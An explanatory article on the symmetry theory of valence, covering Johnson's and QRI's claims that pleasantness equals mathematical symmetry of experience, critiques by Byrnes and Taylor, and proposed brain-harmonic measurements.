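# The Symmetry Theory of Valence and Digital Suffering

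## What the theory claims

The symmetry theory of valence is a hypothesis about what makes experiences feel good or bad. According to the theory, every experience has an exact mathematical description, and the more symmetrical that description is, the better the experience feels. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson proposed the theory in 2016 in a short book, *Principia Qualia*, and then developed it with Andrés Gómez Emilsson at the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a nonprofit they helped found. Both intend it to apply to anything that has experiences, including people, other animals, and computers if any turn out to be conscious.

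### What makes pain feel bad

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. A burn feels bad, for example, and a warm bath feels good. Valence covers "pleasure" in the inclusive sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) describes, which takes in all joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment, and "pain" in an equally inclusive sense. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience in general, such as the look of red or the hurt of a burn.

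In its wiki article *Symmetry Theory of Valence*, QRI likens consciousness to a canvas on which the brain paints, and treats pleasantness as a property of the whole painting rather than of any one patch. The article gives several reasons to doubt the everyday view that some things are simply pleasant and others are not. A catchy song and an absorbing problem can each be fun but spoil one another. Lying on a beach does little for someone who is restless. Some meditators find deep contentment in watching the breath, which hardly anyone would list among life's pleasures.

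Neuroscience goes beyond the everyday answer, but Johnson explains in the first part of his book why he still finds it incomplete. According to QRI's *PrincipiaQualia*, a summary of the book, one common approach explains valence by what it does for the animal. Good and bad feelings might be signals that reinforce behaviour, or they might set how much risk to take, since happy people are more open to new things and a low mood brings caution. Johnson objects that such accounts have exceptions. The best-known involves the difference between wanting, the pull towards a thing, and liking, the pleasure of having it, which Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separated in a 1998 review of what dopamine does. A drug addict may want the drug badly and enjoy it very little, and advanced meditators report great pleasure with almost no craving. Neither case should occur if valence were just the signal that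 makes an animal go back for more.

A different approach looks for the brain regions that produce pleasure and pain. Pain seems to involve more regions than pleasure and to be easier to cause. But regions that contribute to pleasure do not always do so, and some contribute to both pleasure and pain. Johnson has a deeper objection that would hold even if all these regions were known. Calling a region a "pleasure center" identifies its location, but he writes that "we don't have a clue" which properties make it one. In a later online exchange with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, Johnson described this as a possible infinite regress, because one can always ask what makes the center a center of pleasure.

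The gap between wanting and liking counts against equating valence with motivation, but researchers found that gap by distinguishing two functions, and an account of valence in terms of liking alone could still be correct. The point about pleasure centers is a stronger objection. It shows that something is missing from the usual answers, but not that the missing thing has to be a single mathematical property.

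### Function and physical state

The options for filling the gap depend on an older dispute about what determines experience. Functionalism is the view that a mind's experience depends on what its parts do or compute, whatever they are made of. If chips replaced a person's neurons one by one and every step of the processing stayed the same, a functionalist would expect the person to go on feeling exactly as before.

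Johnson and Gómez Emilsson reject this. They hold physicalism about consciousness, the view that experience depends on a system's physical state and not on the program it runs, so two machines running the same program on different hardware might differ in what they feel. The name can mislead, since many functionalists also believe that the world is entirely physical. *Qualia Research Institute*, QRI's statement of its own views, uses "physicalism" alone for an even weaker claim, that the laws of physics fully describe how everything behaves. QRI states its stronger view using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical process that carries out the procedure. QRI looks for consciousness in the physical process rather than in the procedure, where functionalists look for it, and concedes that this is a minority position.

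The symmetry theory does not strictly require the minority position. Johnson told Byrnes that he had tried to keep the theory compatible with many accounts of consciousness by staying agnostic on details. A functionalist who thought that experiences have exact mathematical descriptions could in principle accept it. In practice, QRI assumes physicalism about consciousness in its work on the theory.

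### An object that matches an experience

Johnson took his idea of what a real answer would look like from integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Tononi begins with properties that all experiences seem to share, translates them into requirements on physical systems, and then tries to derive the amount and structure of an experience from the system's causal structure. Johnson is interested in the structure of the experience. Tononi aims to produce, for a given experience, a mathematical object isomorphic to it, meaning that every relation within the experience has a counterpart in the object and vice versa.

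Colour gives a small working example, and Johnson's *Principia Qualia* cites Richard Feynman's observation that colours behave as vectors. A person with ordinary colour vision can match almost any light by mixing three fixed lights. (For a few lights, one of the three has to be added to the light being matched, which counts as a negative amount.) Three numbers therefore specify a colour match, and when two lights overlap, their numbers add. Colour scientists have also arranged colours in a space where distance roughly tracks how different two colours look, with orange between red and yellow. The mathematical object Johnson has in mind would represent a whole experience in this way, including its sounds, aches, thoughts and mood.

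That is a large step. Colour space records which lights look the same and how different others look, and a person blind from birth could learn all of it without learning what red looks like. In *A review of Principia Qualia*, Jessica Taylor calls Johnson's assumption broadly plausible, but says it seems to conflict with the philosopher David Chalmers's view of qualia, in which only the subject has access to the redness of red.

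Johnson calls this assumption qualia formalism and adds two more. Qualia structuralism is the assumption that the object has a rich structure, including at least a topology, which determines what connects to what, and probably a geometry, which adds distances. Valence realism is the assumption that valence is a real, measurable property of conscious states, so that one experience can be better than another as a matter of fact.

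Johnson adopts the aim of integrated information theory (IIT) but not its formulas. His book reviews several criticisms of Φ, IIT's measure of how conscious a system is. Nobody has formally derived Φ from Tononi's requirements, and its definition has changed with each revision of the theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also pointed out that a simple kind of network, an expander graph, would count as far more conscious than a human brain by this measure. Johnson and QRI both conclude that the goal is worth keeping even if the mathematics is wrong. The symmetry theory therefore avoids the problems with IIT's formulas, but it describes a mathematical object that nobody can yet construct. Johnson acknowledges that there is no validated example of such an object from any system, "much less a real brain".

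### The hypothesis

Johnson's hypothesis is about the object that matches a system's experience feature for feature. He proposes that the symmetry of this object "corresponds to how pleasant it is to be that system".

In mathematics, a symmetry is a change that leaves an object as it was. A square has eight: four rotations, including the one that does nothing, and four reflections. Together they form its symmetry group. A rectangle that isn't square has four symmetries, and a four-sided figure whose sides all differ in length has only the one that does nothing. Johnson's 2023 paper, "Qualia Formalism and a Symmetry Theory of Valence", makes the size of the symmetry group the theory's standard measure. On this reading, the better-feeling of two experiences is the one whose mathematical object has the larger symmetry group.

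In a passage that QRI quotes, Johnson writes that calculating the measure exactly may be out of reach for the foreseeable future, and that he does not know how it would behave in an object as large as a human experience. Each added point could break a symmetry, because one point out of place is enough. But added points also tend to add dimensions, which allow many more possible transformations. He does not know which effect is stronger. If the first is, nearly every human experience would have the same symmetry group as the lopsided figure, and counting symmetries could not distinguish joy from agony. He suggests substitutes, including compressibility, which is how far one can shorten a description of the object without losing anything, since symmetrical objects repeat themselves.

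The theory's wording also causes difficulty with suffering, which has a place in Johnson's 2016 book but not in the 2023 measure taken by itself. In the book, Johnson assigns symmetry to pleasant experiences, antisymmetry to unpleasant ones and asymmetry to neutral ones. His examples are a major chord, nails on a chalkboard and white noise. In the usual mathematical sense, an object is antisymmetric if some change turns it into its own negative. The 2023 measure, group size, does not register antisymmetry because it counts only the changes that leave the object the same. Group size is never less than one, and no point on its scale separates neutral experiences from unpleasant ones.

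QRI has also described the hypothesis's role in a finished science of consciousness. Let *D* be the set of all possible brain-imaging records and *S* the space of all possible moments of consciousness. A function *C* would turn a record from *D* into an object in *S*, and an interpreter *I* would map that object to the properties of the experience. The symmetry theory concerns only the last step. It is the claim that the valence given by *I* corresponds to the symmetry of the object. Everything before that step is still missing. The choice of *S* matters because for any pair of *C* and *I*, infinitely many other pairs give the same results through different objects. QRI accepts that the theory would be ill-defined if this choice were arbitrary, and proposes favouring the object that needs the least transformation from the physical description. Johnson suggested in a private conversation in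 2024 that researchers may have no choice left to make once they know which physical stuff carries consciousness and where its boundaries lie.

### Its near enemies

Gómez Emilsson complains that the theory is very easy to caricature. In *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence* (2021), a letter to the blogger Scott Alexander that he published on his own blog, Qualia Computing, he warns of "near enemies", which are claims that sound like the theory but are much more naive.

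Alexander wondered why, if symmetrical things are pleasant, a metronome does not send its listeners into bliss. Gómez Emilsson replies that the regularity has to be in the listener's inner state, and that a regular sound produces a regular state only in someone who can become fully absorbed in it, which few people can. This reply is consistent with the theory, but it weakens another argument for it. QRI also cites the appeal of symmetrical faces and buildings as evidence, on the ground that symmetrical inputs tend to produce symmetrical qualia. That appeal cannot be strong evidence for the theory if a dull metronome is not evidence against it.

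The theory concerns symmetry in the description of an experience, so it does not claim that symmetrical brains are happy. A brain's left and right halves mirror each other about as well in agony as in delight. Johnson told Byrnes that the theory is "not a neuro theory, but a metaphysical one". To connect it to anything a scanner can measure, he also has to assume that symmetry in large-scale brain activity roughly corresponds to symmetry in the description. He states this assumption in the book, and it could be false even if the theory is true.

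Johnson described the link between symmetry and pleasure to Byrnes as an identity, like that between water and H₂O. The subtlest misreading is that symmetry causes pleasure. In 2018, a reader named Sam suggested this in a comment under a published extract from the book, writing that symmetry might often trigger pleasure without being pleasure itself. A cause can fail to produce its effect, or a different cause can produce it, but an identity allows neither. So on Qualia Computing, Gómez Emilsson can allow that, given a damaged enough brain or a strange enough drug, pleasure might not coincide with activity in the pleasure centers, successful prediction or behaviour, and still insist that it will always coincide with symmetry in the correct description of the experience.

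Summaries of the theory often miss this point. Closer To Truth's *QRI's State-Space, Qualia Formalism, Valence Realism*, part of an online survey of theories of consciousness, describes symmetry "in the state-space" as correlating with pleasantness. The state-space is the collection of all possible experiences, whereas Johnson's symmetry is a property of the object that represents a single experience. "Correlating" is also too weak, although Johnson's own wording in 2016, "corresponds to", was imprecise too.

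QRI also presents the identity as a universal law of nature, not one specific to human brains. A single conscious being whose pleasure failed to track the symmetry of its experience would refute it. However, the law covers only conscious systems, and the theory leaves open which systems are conscious. We therefore can't infer from the symmetry of a snowflake or a computer whether it feels pleasure.

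### The authors and QRI, 2016 to 2026

Johnson published the hypothesis in *Principia Qualia* in November 2016, at first calling it "Symmetry in the Topology of Phenomenology". Gómez Emilsson, who later became its main advocate, was by his own account very sceptical at first and took about three years to come round. He asked whether what feels good is something computational, such as making fewer prediction errors, or something in the physical implementation, such as a lack of dissonance, and settled on the second by elimination. Much of what persuaded him came from his own experiences of meditation and other intense states. Nobody else can inspect that evidence, so it explains the strength of his conviction better than it supports the theory. He then began turning the idea into something researchers could measure in brains.

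The EA Forum's *Qualia Research Institute* dates QRI's founding to December 2018 and lists Romeo Stevens as a third founder alongside Johnson and Gómez Emilsson. Johnson later stepped down from the board and wrote in an online comment that he had "ended all affiliation with the institution". QRI places his departure before June 2023, when he released "Qualia Formalism and a Symmetry Theory of Valence", and regards that paper as mainly an abbreviated version of the book. Johnson sees more of a difference. Replying to Taylor's *A review of Principia Qualia*, he said the paper was clearer about why he borrows symmetry from physics, with better empirical tests and narrower ambitions. He also told her he had moved from hedonic utilitarianism, the ethics of maximising pleasure and minimising pain, towards virtue ethics. One can accept his account of what pleasure is without believing that it should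 be maximised.

He has kept the theory since leaving. *A Paradigm for AI Consciousness* (Johnson, 2024) again gives symmetry a leading role, alongside physicalism about consciousness. His newer work includes "vasocomputation", a proposal about the role of blood vessels in the mind, which he has discussed on the biologist Michael Levin's podcast.

Gómez Emilsson remains QRI's president and director of research. In November 2025 the institute announced in Qualia Computing's *QRI Research Revealed* that it was seeking $1.5 million for its 2026 programme. The following summer it held a research retreat in Tepoztlán, Mexico, to compare deep meditative states with those induced by the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT, in part to study how symmetry relates to valence. Gómez Emilsson presented the work in Copenhagen that October, at a conference on models of consciousness with more than 250 participants. In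 Qualia Computing's *QRI Copenhagen Meetup on October 23rd; and Reflections on Models of Consciousness^7* (2026), he still credits the symmetry theory to Johnson. He also mentions, and promises to say more about, a new idea for modelling valence with the Helmholtz decomposition, a standard way to split a field of arrows into a part that spreads out or converges and a part that swirls.

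## The argument for symmetry, and where it is disputed

Johnson does not derive symmetry from anything more basic. He makes a series of claims, each of which leaves fewer candidates for what valence could be, and symmetry is the candidate he thinks fits best at the end. In outline:

1. Every experience has a mathematical object that matches it feature for feature (qualia formalism).
2. That object has a rich structure (qualia structuralism).
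3. Valence is a real, measurable property of conscious states (valence realism).
4. Valence is a global, simple, atomic and important feature of experience, so the property that matches it in the object should be all of these too.
5. Of the mathematical properties that meet this description, symmetry fits the remaining evidence best.

### The three assumptions

Johnson defends each of the three assumptions by asking what would follow if it were false. If qualia formalism were false, nobody could ever quantify consciousness. Johnson thinks this is unlikely because the history of science gives no sign that any phenomenon is intrinsically unquantifiable.

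*The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview* (Gómez Emilsson, 2020) compares two historical cases that point in different directions. Lightning and magnets turned out to obey the same four equations. People also used to think that a vital substance separated the living from the dead, but biologists found a great deal of molecular complexity and no equation for life. Gómez Emilsson expects consciousness to turn out like electromagnetism. He says QRI assumes this partly because it is a productive way to work, which is a sensible reason for a research group to adopt the assumption but isn't evidence that it is true.

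Qualia structuralism has a better defence. People are good at predicting what they will feel, which they couldn't do if experience had no regularities, so experience has some structure. Johnson is more tentative about whether the structure includes distances. He makes three points, only the last of which is about experience: IIT represents its results in a vector space, physicists represent quantum states in a highly structured space, and our awareness of space is plainly geometric.

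Johnson says that without valence realism we could say very little about ethics with any confidence, but that unwelcome conclusion could still be true. He also observes that people act as if some experiences were objectively better than others, down to very fine differences. This shows that each of us can rank our own experiences, but not that one natural property lies behind all the rankings. Byrnes suspects that there is no such property. He thinks "pleasure" is a learned concept, full of social associations, that need not match any natural category of brain process. Johnson replied that which of them was right was one of the most interesting questions in the universe, and the rest of his argument depends on the answer.

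### From valence to symmetry

Johnson reasons that if an experience and its mathematical object match exactly, any clean distinction between features of the experience also applies to properties of the object. We can therefore work out what kind of property to look for before anyone has built such an object. Pleasantness seems to pervade a whole experience, whereas a patch of green sits in one part of it, so valence is global. Valence also seems simple and not made of other feelings, and it matters to whoever has it.

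An exact match preserves relations, but it does not obviously preserve simplicity or importance. A property's simplicity depends partly on the language used to describe it, and something that feels simple might need a very long formula. Gómez Emilsson's own account also gives reason to doubt that valence is atomic. He describes someone who is enjoying a concert, needs the toilet and has just been through a break-up. He says the pleasant and distressing parts of that experience collapse into whether the person is having a good time, but he gives no rule for the collapse. The overall verdict might be a basic feature of the experience or a summary the person makes of several features.

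Even if valence has all four features, so do many mathematical properties. An object's number of dimensions, its total volume and whether it is all in one piece are all global and simple. Johnson therefore offers further hints that point toward symmetry. Pleasure seems to need more specialised brain regions than pain, which QRI takes as a sign that good states require more coordination. Extreme states, good or bad, seem to contain little information. Brains are full of rhythms and resonance, and physicists keep finding that symmetry is fundamental.

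Symmetry's role in physics is some reason to expect symmetry to matter somewhere in experience, but not specifically in how pleasant an experience is. For example, the preprint *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* uses symmetry groups to describe the qualities of experience in general.

Johnson writes that "none of these heuristics determine the answer," though he thinks that together they greatly narrow the search. In a later online discussion, he called the last step of the argument a "huge, huge, huge jump" that none of his premises require.

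### Music and screeching trains

Johnson's most concrete hint is what he calls the non-adaptedness principle. Evolution should have made each thing pleasant roughly in proportion to how useful it was for our ancestors to seek it out. If something feels much better or worse than this would predict, the difference may be a clue to how brains produce valence.

Johnson's main example is music. He grants that people use it to show off and to bond, but he thinks something very powerful remains without the lyrics, performance and company, and that a little dissonance can destroy it. For example, two favourite songs played at once feel worse than either alone. He cites a 2002 study by Trainor, Tsang and Cheung, which found that consonance was a primary factor in which sounds pleased infants aged two and four months. Most other animals do not seem to enjoy human music, but Snowdon and Teie reported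 in 2010 that animals preferred music to silence once the researchers had adapted it to pitches and tempos that suit the animals' hearing.

An article on Gómez Emilsson's blog blames dissonance for the awful sound of the Bay Area Rapid Transit trains that serve San Francisco. Trains are too recent for humans to have evolved a specific aversion to their sound. Gómez Emilsson takes his explanation of dissonance from the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. When a pianist plays two notes a semitone apart, many of their overtones are so close in frequency that they interfere, and the loudness wavers rapidly, which makes the sound wave less regular. If the notes are an octave apart, the overtones line up and the wavering disappears.

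The train example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gómez Emilsson also offers an evolutionary explanation for it. By his analysis, a baby's cry is about as dissonant as any sound a human can make, because adults have to want it to stop. People who find harsh cries unbearable may well find harsh train noise unbearable too. He similarly concedes that symmetrical faces may appeal to us because symmetry signals few harmful mutations.

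The evidence from music is harder to dismiss, and it suggests some link between regular sound and pleasure. But that link could come from how human hearing works and might not hold for every conscious being. Johnson himself accepts that the pleasantness of consonance is too obvious to count as a novel prediction.

### Counting symmetries

If the argument succeeds and valence is symmetry, one still has to say how much symmetry an experience has. Johnson measures this by the size of the symmetry group, which is 8 for a square.

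Moving one corner of the square in almost any direction, however slightly, reduces the number of symmetries from 8 to 1. If the corner moves exactly along its diagonal, the reflection across that diagonal survives and the number is 2. Johnson acknowledges this fragility, which is a serious problem for a theory of feelings because feelings don't usually disappear at the slightest disturbance.

QRI notes a similar problem with chords. Two notes whose frequencies are in the ratio 2:3 sound good together, and a common explanation is that the whole numbers in the ratio are small. But 201:301 is almost the same ratio, and its numbers are large. Researchers have therefore devised measures of consonance that change smoothly with the ratio. Johnson's substitutes for group size, such as compressibility, would likewise have to change smoothly across experiences.

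Group size also fails to distinguish between objects with very few symmetries, or between objects with infinitely many. UC Santa Barbara's *Sharpening Occam's razor* uses ink blots to explain how this became a problem for philosophers who hoped to compare mathematical structures by their symmetries. No two blots are alike, yet all the asymmetric ones have the same symmetry group. A circle and a sphere both have infinitely many symmetries, and the two infinities are the same size. Counting independent rotations could still rank the sphere higher, since it has three and the circle has one, but that is a different measure from group size.

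Qualia structuralism makes the problem worse, because adding structure to a fixed set of points can remove symmetries but never create them. A square has eight symmetries, for example, but only two of them leave it unchanged if one corner is painted red. The more structure the object behind an experience has, the more likely it is that its only symmetry is the trivial one, which leaves every point in place.

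The count also depends on how one represents the object. A rectangle two centimetres long and one centimetre high has 4 symmetries. Halving the scale along its length turns it into a square, which has 8, although every point keeps the same neighbours. EuclideanSpace's *Maths*, an online reference, makes the general point that one has to define distances before defining a symmetry group of this kind. In an experience, the two directions might be hue and loudness, and somebody would have to decide how much louder a sound must get to match the step from red to orange. Keeping only the topology does not solve the problem, because the square, the rectangle and every irregular four-sided figure then become the same shape, and the theory cannot rank them.

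QRI would choose between representations by preferring the one whose transformation from the physical facts has the shortest description. It also expects that plausible candidates will not differ dramatically in how symmetrical they are. The rectangle example shows why this is not enough, since "halve the horizontal scale" is a very short instruction but doubles the number of symmetries. QRI's applications of the theory also usually assume that symmetrical music leads to a symmetrical object, which is a large part of what QRI needs to show.

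Johnson's hope that physics will leave no choice is more promising, because nobody would then be free to stretch an axis. But researchers would then have to find symmetries in the physical activity of a brain, and Byrnes says he knows of none except the trivial one, which leaves everything where it is.

### Pleasant, unpleasant and neutral

A low symmetry count cannot represent suffering, because white noise would also have a low count and is merely dull. Johnson's three-way scheme of 2016 therefore puts antisymmetry in a separate category.

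Antisymmetry in the usual mathematical sense does not correspond to unpleasantness. A cosine wave is symmetric because reflecting it about zero leaves it unchanged, while a sine wave is antisymmetric because the same reflection turns it into its own negative. Yet they are the same pure tone started a quarter of a cycle apart, and they sound identical.

Gómez Emilsson describes a terrible experience as a nearly perfect pattern with faults in it, like a lattice that is regular except for a few breaks. He says a massage sends even waves of pleasure through the body, whereas pain feels like pinch points and tears in the continuity of the skin. He describes the best experiences on the psychedelic DMT as perfectly repeating honeycombs and the worst as slightly discordant ones, and says the two lie right next to each other. People who take 5-MeO-DMT often report either the best experience of their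 lives or the worst, as one might expect if the two are so close together.

These are introspective reports, many from people on powerful drugs, and they may not generalise. But if Gómez Emilsson is right, no single scale of symmetry can rank experiences by pleasantness.

| Pattern | Size of symmetry group | Compressibility | Valence in the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect lattice | Large | Very high | Very good |
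| Lattice with a few faults | Usually 1 | High | Very bad |
| White noise | 1 | Very low | Neutral |

Agony scores the same as white noise when symmetry is measured by the size of the symmetry group, but well above white noise and only just below bliss when it is measured by compressibility. On any scale from perfect order to perfect disorder, valence would start high, fall sharply almost at once, and then rise back to neutral.

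Johnson partly allows for this in his book, where he writes that describing valence takes slightly less than two degrees of freedom, which means that one number is not quite enough. If so, the symmetry of the object doesn't fix valence by itself, and suffering needs its own quantity. Johnson says he could formalise pain as well, but he held back because he worried that such research might be an information hazard, meaning knowledge that does harm when it spreads. His caution is understandable, but it leaves the theory's account of suffering without a formula that anyone can check.

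### Byrnes and the missing definition

Byrnes questioned Johnson's use of the word "symmetry". Mirroring a brain front to back would put the frontal lobe where the visual areas are, so the result would not be the same brain. He couldn't think of a symmetry of experience either, and joked that if someone can think of nothing but cucumber sandwiches, perhaps their mind stays the same when the concepts of rain and snow are swapped. Compressibility seemed no better to him, because someone whose toe hurts so much that they can think of nothing else has a horrible experience that contains little information.

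Gómez Emilsson's faulty lattice could account for the toe example, because it allows an experience to be both simple and terrible. Johnson replied that nobody yet knows the mathematical space in which experiences belong, but that once somebody does, the right measure of symmetry should be obvious, with nothing left to adjust. Byrnes had objected to calling the theory a "crisp formalism" when its main term was undefined. Johnson partly agreed, and fairly described it instead as a "dependent formalism" that relies on "something that doesn't yet exist".

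Byrnes also had a more basic reason for disbelief. He expects suffering to be part of the calculations that brains evolved to make. He compared the theory to a claim about the bits in the memory of a computer running *Super Mario*: that Mario is doing well whenever they form long runs, like 1111100000, and badly whenever they alternate quickly, like 1010101010. Byrnes would accept that this was possible, but he would call it a coincidence and not an explanation, because how well Mario is doing depends on what the bits represent in the program, which is unrelated to their large-scale pattern.

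Johnson agreed about Mario but doubted that brains work that way. If a brain computes with harmonies, settling step by step into more harmonious states, its large-scale pattern might show how well it is doing. Another participant, defending the theory, thought the viscosity of a liquid was a better comparison than game memory, because viscosity depends on overall physical structure. Which comparison someone prefers will depend a lot on whether they are already a functionalist. But Johnson's reply also depends on how brains actually work. If they compute the way Byrnes thinks, symmetry in their activity would track pleasure only by chance.

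### How a pattern could make someone say "ouch"

People who suffer complain, wince and try to make it stop, so suffering has to affect particular neurons. Byrnes could not see how a brain-wide pattern would do this, because a single neuron has no easy access to the harmonies of the whole brain, just as a single bit of memory contains almost no information about the pattern in all the others. By contrast, if suffering were a signal carried by one chemical, evolution could have wired it to whatever circuits needed it. He also could not see how torture, which starts with signals in particular nerves, would systematically change the pattern of the entire brain.

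The theory has a better answer to the reverse case, where a small local change could in principle affect the whole brain. Johnson's book predicts that pain-sensing nerves and the brain regions that process their signals sit at critical points in the network, where a small input can disrupt a great deal. Pleasure centers would work as "tuning knobs" for the harmony of the brain. Gómez Emilsson compares them to shortcuts in a grid of clocks. In a large grid where each clock influences only its neighbours, the clocks usually synchronize only in patches, but adding a few long-distance links can synchronize the whole grid.

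The pattern's influence on speech and behaviour is harder to explain. Johnson said he didn't want to use the theory's metaphysical status to avoid the question. He proposes that brains move towards symmetry on many scales at once, from small regions to larger circuits to the whole brain, so that information can pass between the scales. He admitted that the mechanism is far from trivial. The theory's defender in the same discussion suggested that the brain's electromagnetic field might act on individual neurons.

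Nearly all the evidence for the theory comes from people's reports that some regular state felt wonderful. If symmetry did not reliably influence what people say, those reports would not be evidence for the theory.

One of Byrnes's objections no longer stands. He had said that symmetries carry too little information to distinguish a sore arm from a sore finger or from guilt. A reader replied that how bad something feels might be separate from what is wrong, and much simpler, and Byrnes said he believed this himself.

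### Rocks, dark rooms and boredom

Taylor objects that Johnson skips too many levels between physics and experience. To test his idea, Johnson treats symmetry in physical activity as a stand-in for symmetry in the experience. Taylor says a uniform rock would count as happy by that standard.

The theory does not imply this, because it applies only to conscious systems. Johnson also notes that IIT's measure of consciousness falls quickly as a system approaches perfect symmetry, so a rock might be too uniform to feel anything. But the same reasoning suggests that the best possible experiences border on no experience at all. Gómez Emilsson seems comfortable with that and expects the very best states to contain close to zero information, but Taylor thinks symmetry would be a bad thing to maximise.

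Most people will have a simpler doubt, that perfect order is boring. Neuroscientists who think brains work to minimise surprise face a version of this objection called the dark-room problem. Nothing is less surprising than a dark, silent room, so their view would seem to imply that everyone should go and sit in one, but people don't.

Gómez Emilsson answers that a dark room can be wonderful. At first it clashes with what a person expects of the world, and he says on Qualia Computing that these failed predictions feel bad because of the dissonance they cause. With enough practice, the person comes to expect the room and it starts to feel great. He cites the jhanas, states of deep absorption in which Buddhist meditators report intense bliss with very little happening in their minds.

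For everyone else, Gómez Emilsson and Johnson appeal to boredom, which they regard as an evolved safeguard, since an animal that could reach bliss by staring at a regular pattern would starve. Gómez Emilsson says that when a brain has nothing left to learn from a pattern, it adds dissonance until the person moves on, which is why nobody stays happy forever in a cathedral. Music gets around the safeguard by being a little unpredictable, and Johnson thinks syncopated rhythms do this.

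The boredom explanation is plausible, since boredom does stop people from doing one thing for ever and evolution had reason to produce it. But it can also explain away a lot of contrary evidence. When something regular feels better than evolution would predict, as music does, Johnson counts it in favour of the theory, and when something regular leaves people cold, he can attribute that to boredom. The researcher Carl Shulman made the related point to him that this treatment of boredom seemed to allow for a quite imperfect match between symmetry and how a mind functions. Gómez Emilsson's version does make a testable prediction. If boredom works by adding dissonance, the brain of someone who is tiring of a steady tone should become measurably less harmonious over time.

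## Measuring harmony in the brain

Nobody can yet write down the mathematical object that corresponds to an experience, so its symmetry can't be measured directly. Johnson wrote in 2016 that researchers would ideally measure the symmetry of these objects for many people and compare the results with how good those people said they felt. For now, every test has to use a proxy, something measurable that should rise and fall with the object's symmetry.

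Johnson makes two assumptions to connect the proxy to the object. The first, mentioned above, is that symmetry in brain activity roughly corresponds to symmetry in the object. The second is that symmetry is roughly fractal, meaning that it shows up at nearly every place and scale. A rough measurement of one small part of the brain would then be enough, even if that part doesn't contribute to consciousness.

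Johnson calls these assumptions "fairly modest", but his argument depends mostly on them. Taken literally, the fractal assumption looks false. Closing one's eyes usually strengthens a regular brain rhythm of about ten cycles a second at the back of the head, but most people don't find closing their eyes blissful. In *A review of Principia Qualia*, Taylor objects that testing such correlations tells us little without a broader theory of consciousness. That seems too strict, since people built useful thermometers long before they knew what heat was. But a proxy is only useful if it tracks how people feel, and Johnson's predictions were meant to test whether symmetry does.

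### The predictions of 2016

Johnson predicted that more pleasant brain states would be more compressible, provided that researchers compared people who were equally conscious. Without that condition, the slow, regular waves of deep sleep would count as very pleasant. The prediction fits badly with Gómez Emilsson's picture of agony as a faulty lattice. If he is right, the test could distinguish bliss from boredom but could hardly distinguish bliss from agony.

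Johnson also predicted how transcranial magnetic stimulation of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, would feel. The technique uses a changing magnetic field to make neurons fire. He predicted that gentle stimulation at 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 hertz (cycles per second) together, along with seven higher frequencies up to 148 hertz, would feel significantly more pleasant than stimulation at 1.01, 2.01, 3.98, 6.02, 7.99 and 12.03 hertz, with the higher frequencies similarly detuned.

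This is impressively specific, but the two patterns are very similar. Rhythms at 1.01 and 2.01 hertz are only 0.01 hertz off an exact octave, so they take 100 seconds to drift out of step and back. Even the most detuned frequency, 147.93 hertz instead of 148, takes about 14 seconds to slip by one cycle. If volunteers felt no difference in a short session, a defender could reasonably say that the stimulation had hardly differed. Johnson said that the experiment might need custom hardware and was well outside his budget.

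Johnson's cheaper alternative used the vagus nerve, which connects the brain to many organs and has a branch in the ear. The company Nervana sold an earpiece that stimulated this nerve with electrical pulses in time with music. He predicted that harmonious music with synchronised pulses would feel best. The same music would feel less good with unsynchronised pulses and worse still with dissonant ones, and dissonant noise with dissonant pulses would feel "pretty awful".

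Much of that ranking would be unsurprising on any theory, because people dislike dissonant noise. The company synchronised the pulses to mask the discomfort they caused, so synchronised pulses might feel better because people notice them less. A fairer test would keep the music the same and vary only the pulses, with all the patterns equally noticeable.

### Breaking brain activity into harmonics

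In 2017 Gómez Emilsson found a more general way to look for harmony, using a technique that the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy and two colleagues had published the year before. A metal plate has natural patterns of vibration that depend on its shape. Sand sprinkled on the plate reveals them by gathering along the lines that stay still. Atasoy calculated the equivalent patterns, called connectome harmonics, for the brain's wiring, or connectome.

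Three brain regions connected in a row, A to B to C, are enough to show how this works. Their wiring has three harmonics:

- All three regions are equally active: (1, 1, 1).
- The two ends are opposite and the middle is still: (1, 0, −1).
- The middle is opposite to both ends: (1, −2, 1).

Any activity in the three regions is a sum of these patterns. For example, if A is active at level 6 and the others are silent, the activity is (6, 0, 0). This equals twice the pattern with all three equal, plus three times the pattern with opposite ends, plus once the pattern with the opposite middle. Each harmonic's power is the square of its multiplier times the sum of the squares in its pattern. The powers are therefore 12, 18 and 6, or a third, a half and a sixth of the total. A real analysis does the same for thousands of points on the brain's surface, usually using activity recorded by functional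 magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood.

Researchers outside QRI also use the method. Cabral and Sun (2026), in *Beyond networks*, interpret such patterns as resonances, like those of a drum or a bridge, that a disturbance would set off more readily than other patterns. Other neuroscientists have found that the mix of harmonics changes in one direction when people lose consciousness and in the opposite direction on LSD or ketamine. This work supports using harmonics to describe brain activity, but it does not imply that harmony feels good.

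### Scoring the dissonance

Gómez Emilsson (2017), in *Quantifying Bliss*, proposed to turn the list of harmonics into a measure of valence, which he called the Consonance Dissonance Noise Signature (CDNS). The procedure has four steps:

1. Break the recorded activity into connectome harmonics and note the power of each.
2. Count whatever the harmonics cannot explain as noise.
3. Give each pair of harmonics a dissonance score, which depends on how close their frequencies are and on the power of the weaker one, and add up the scores.
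4. Subtract that total from "all of the interactions that could have existed", and call the remainder consonance.

The result is a spectrum for each of the three quantities, so two equally pleasant moods can still differ in whether their consonance is in the high or low frequencies.

The measurement depends on the dissonance score. Gómez Emilsson says that two harmonics clash when they fall within a "critical window" of one another, and he refers to a 2008 thesis by Song Hui Chon on the consonance of musical tones for a more precise function. He doesn't specify how wide the window should be for brain rhythms.

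A well-known formula for sounds shows why the width matters. The engineer and musician William Sethares fitted it to experiments in which people judged pairs of pure tones. For two equally loud tones with frequencies *f* and *g*, where *f* is the lower, the dissonance is

*D* = e^(−3.5*x*) − e^(−5.75*x*), where *x* = 0.24(*g* − *f*) / (0.021*f* + 19).

| Pair | Gap | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|
| 440 and 466 Hz (a semitone) | 26 Hz | 0.181 |
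| 440 and 880 Hz (an octave) | 440 Hz | 0.000 |
| 10 and 11 Hz | 1 Hz | 0.027 |
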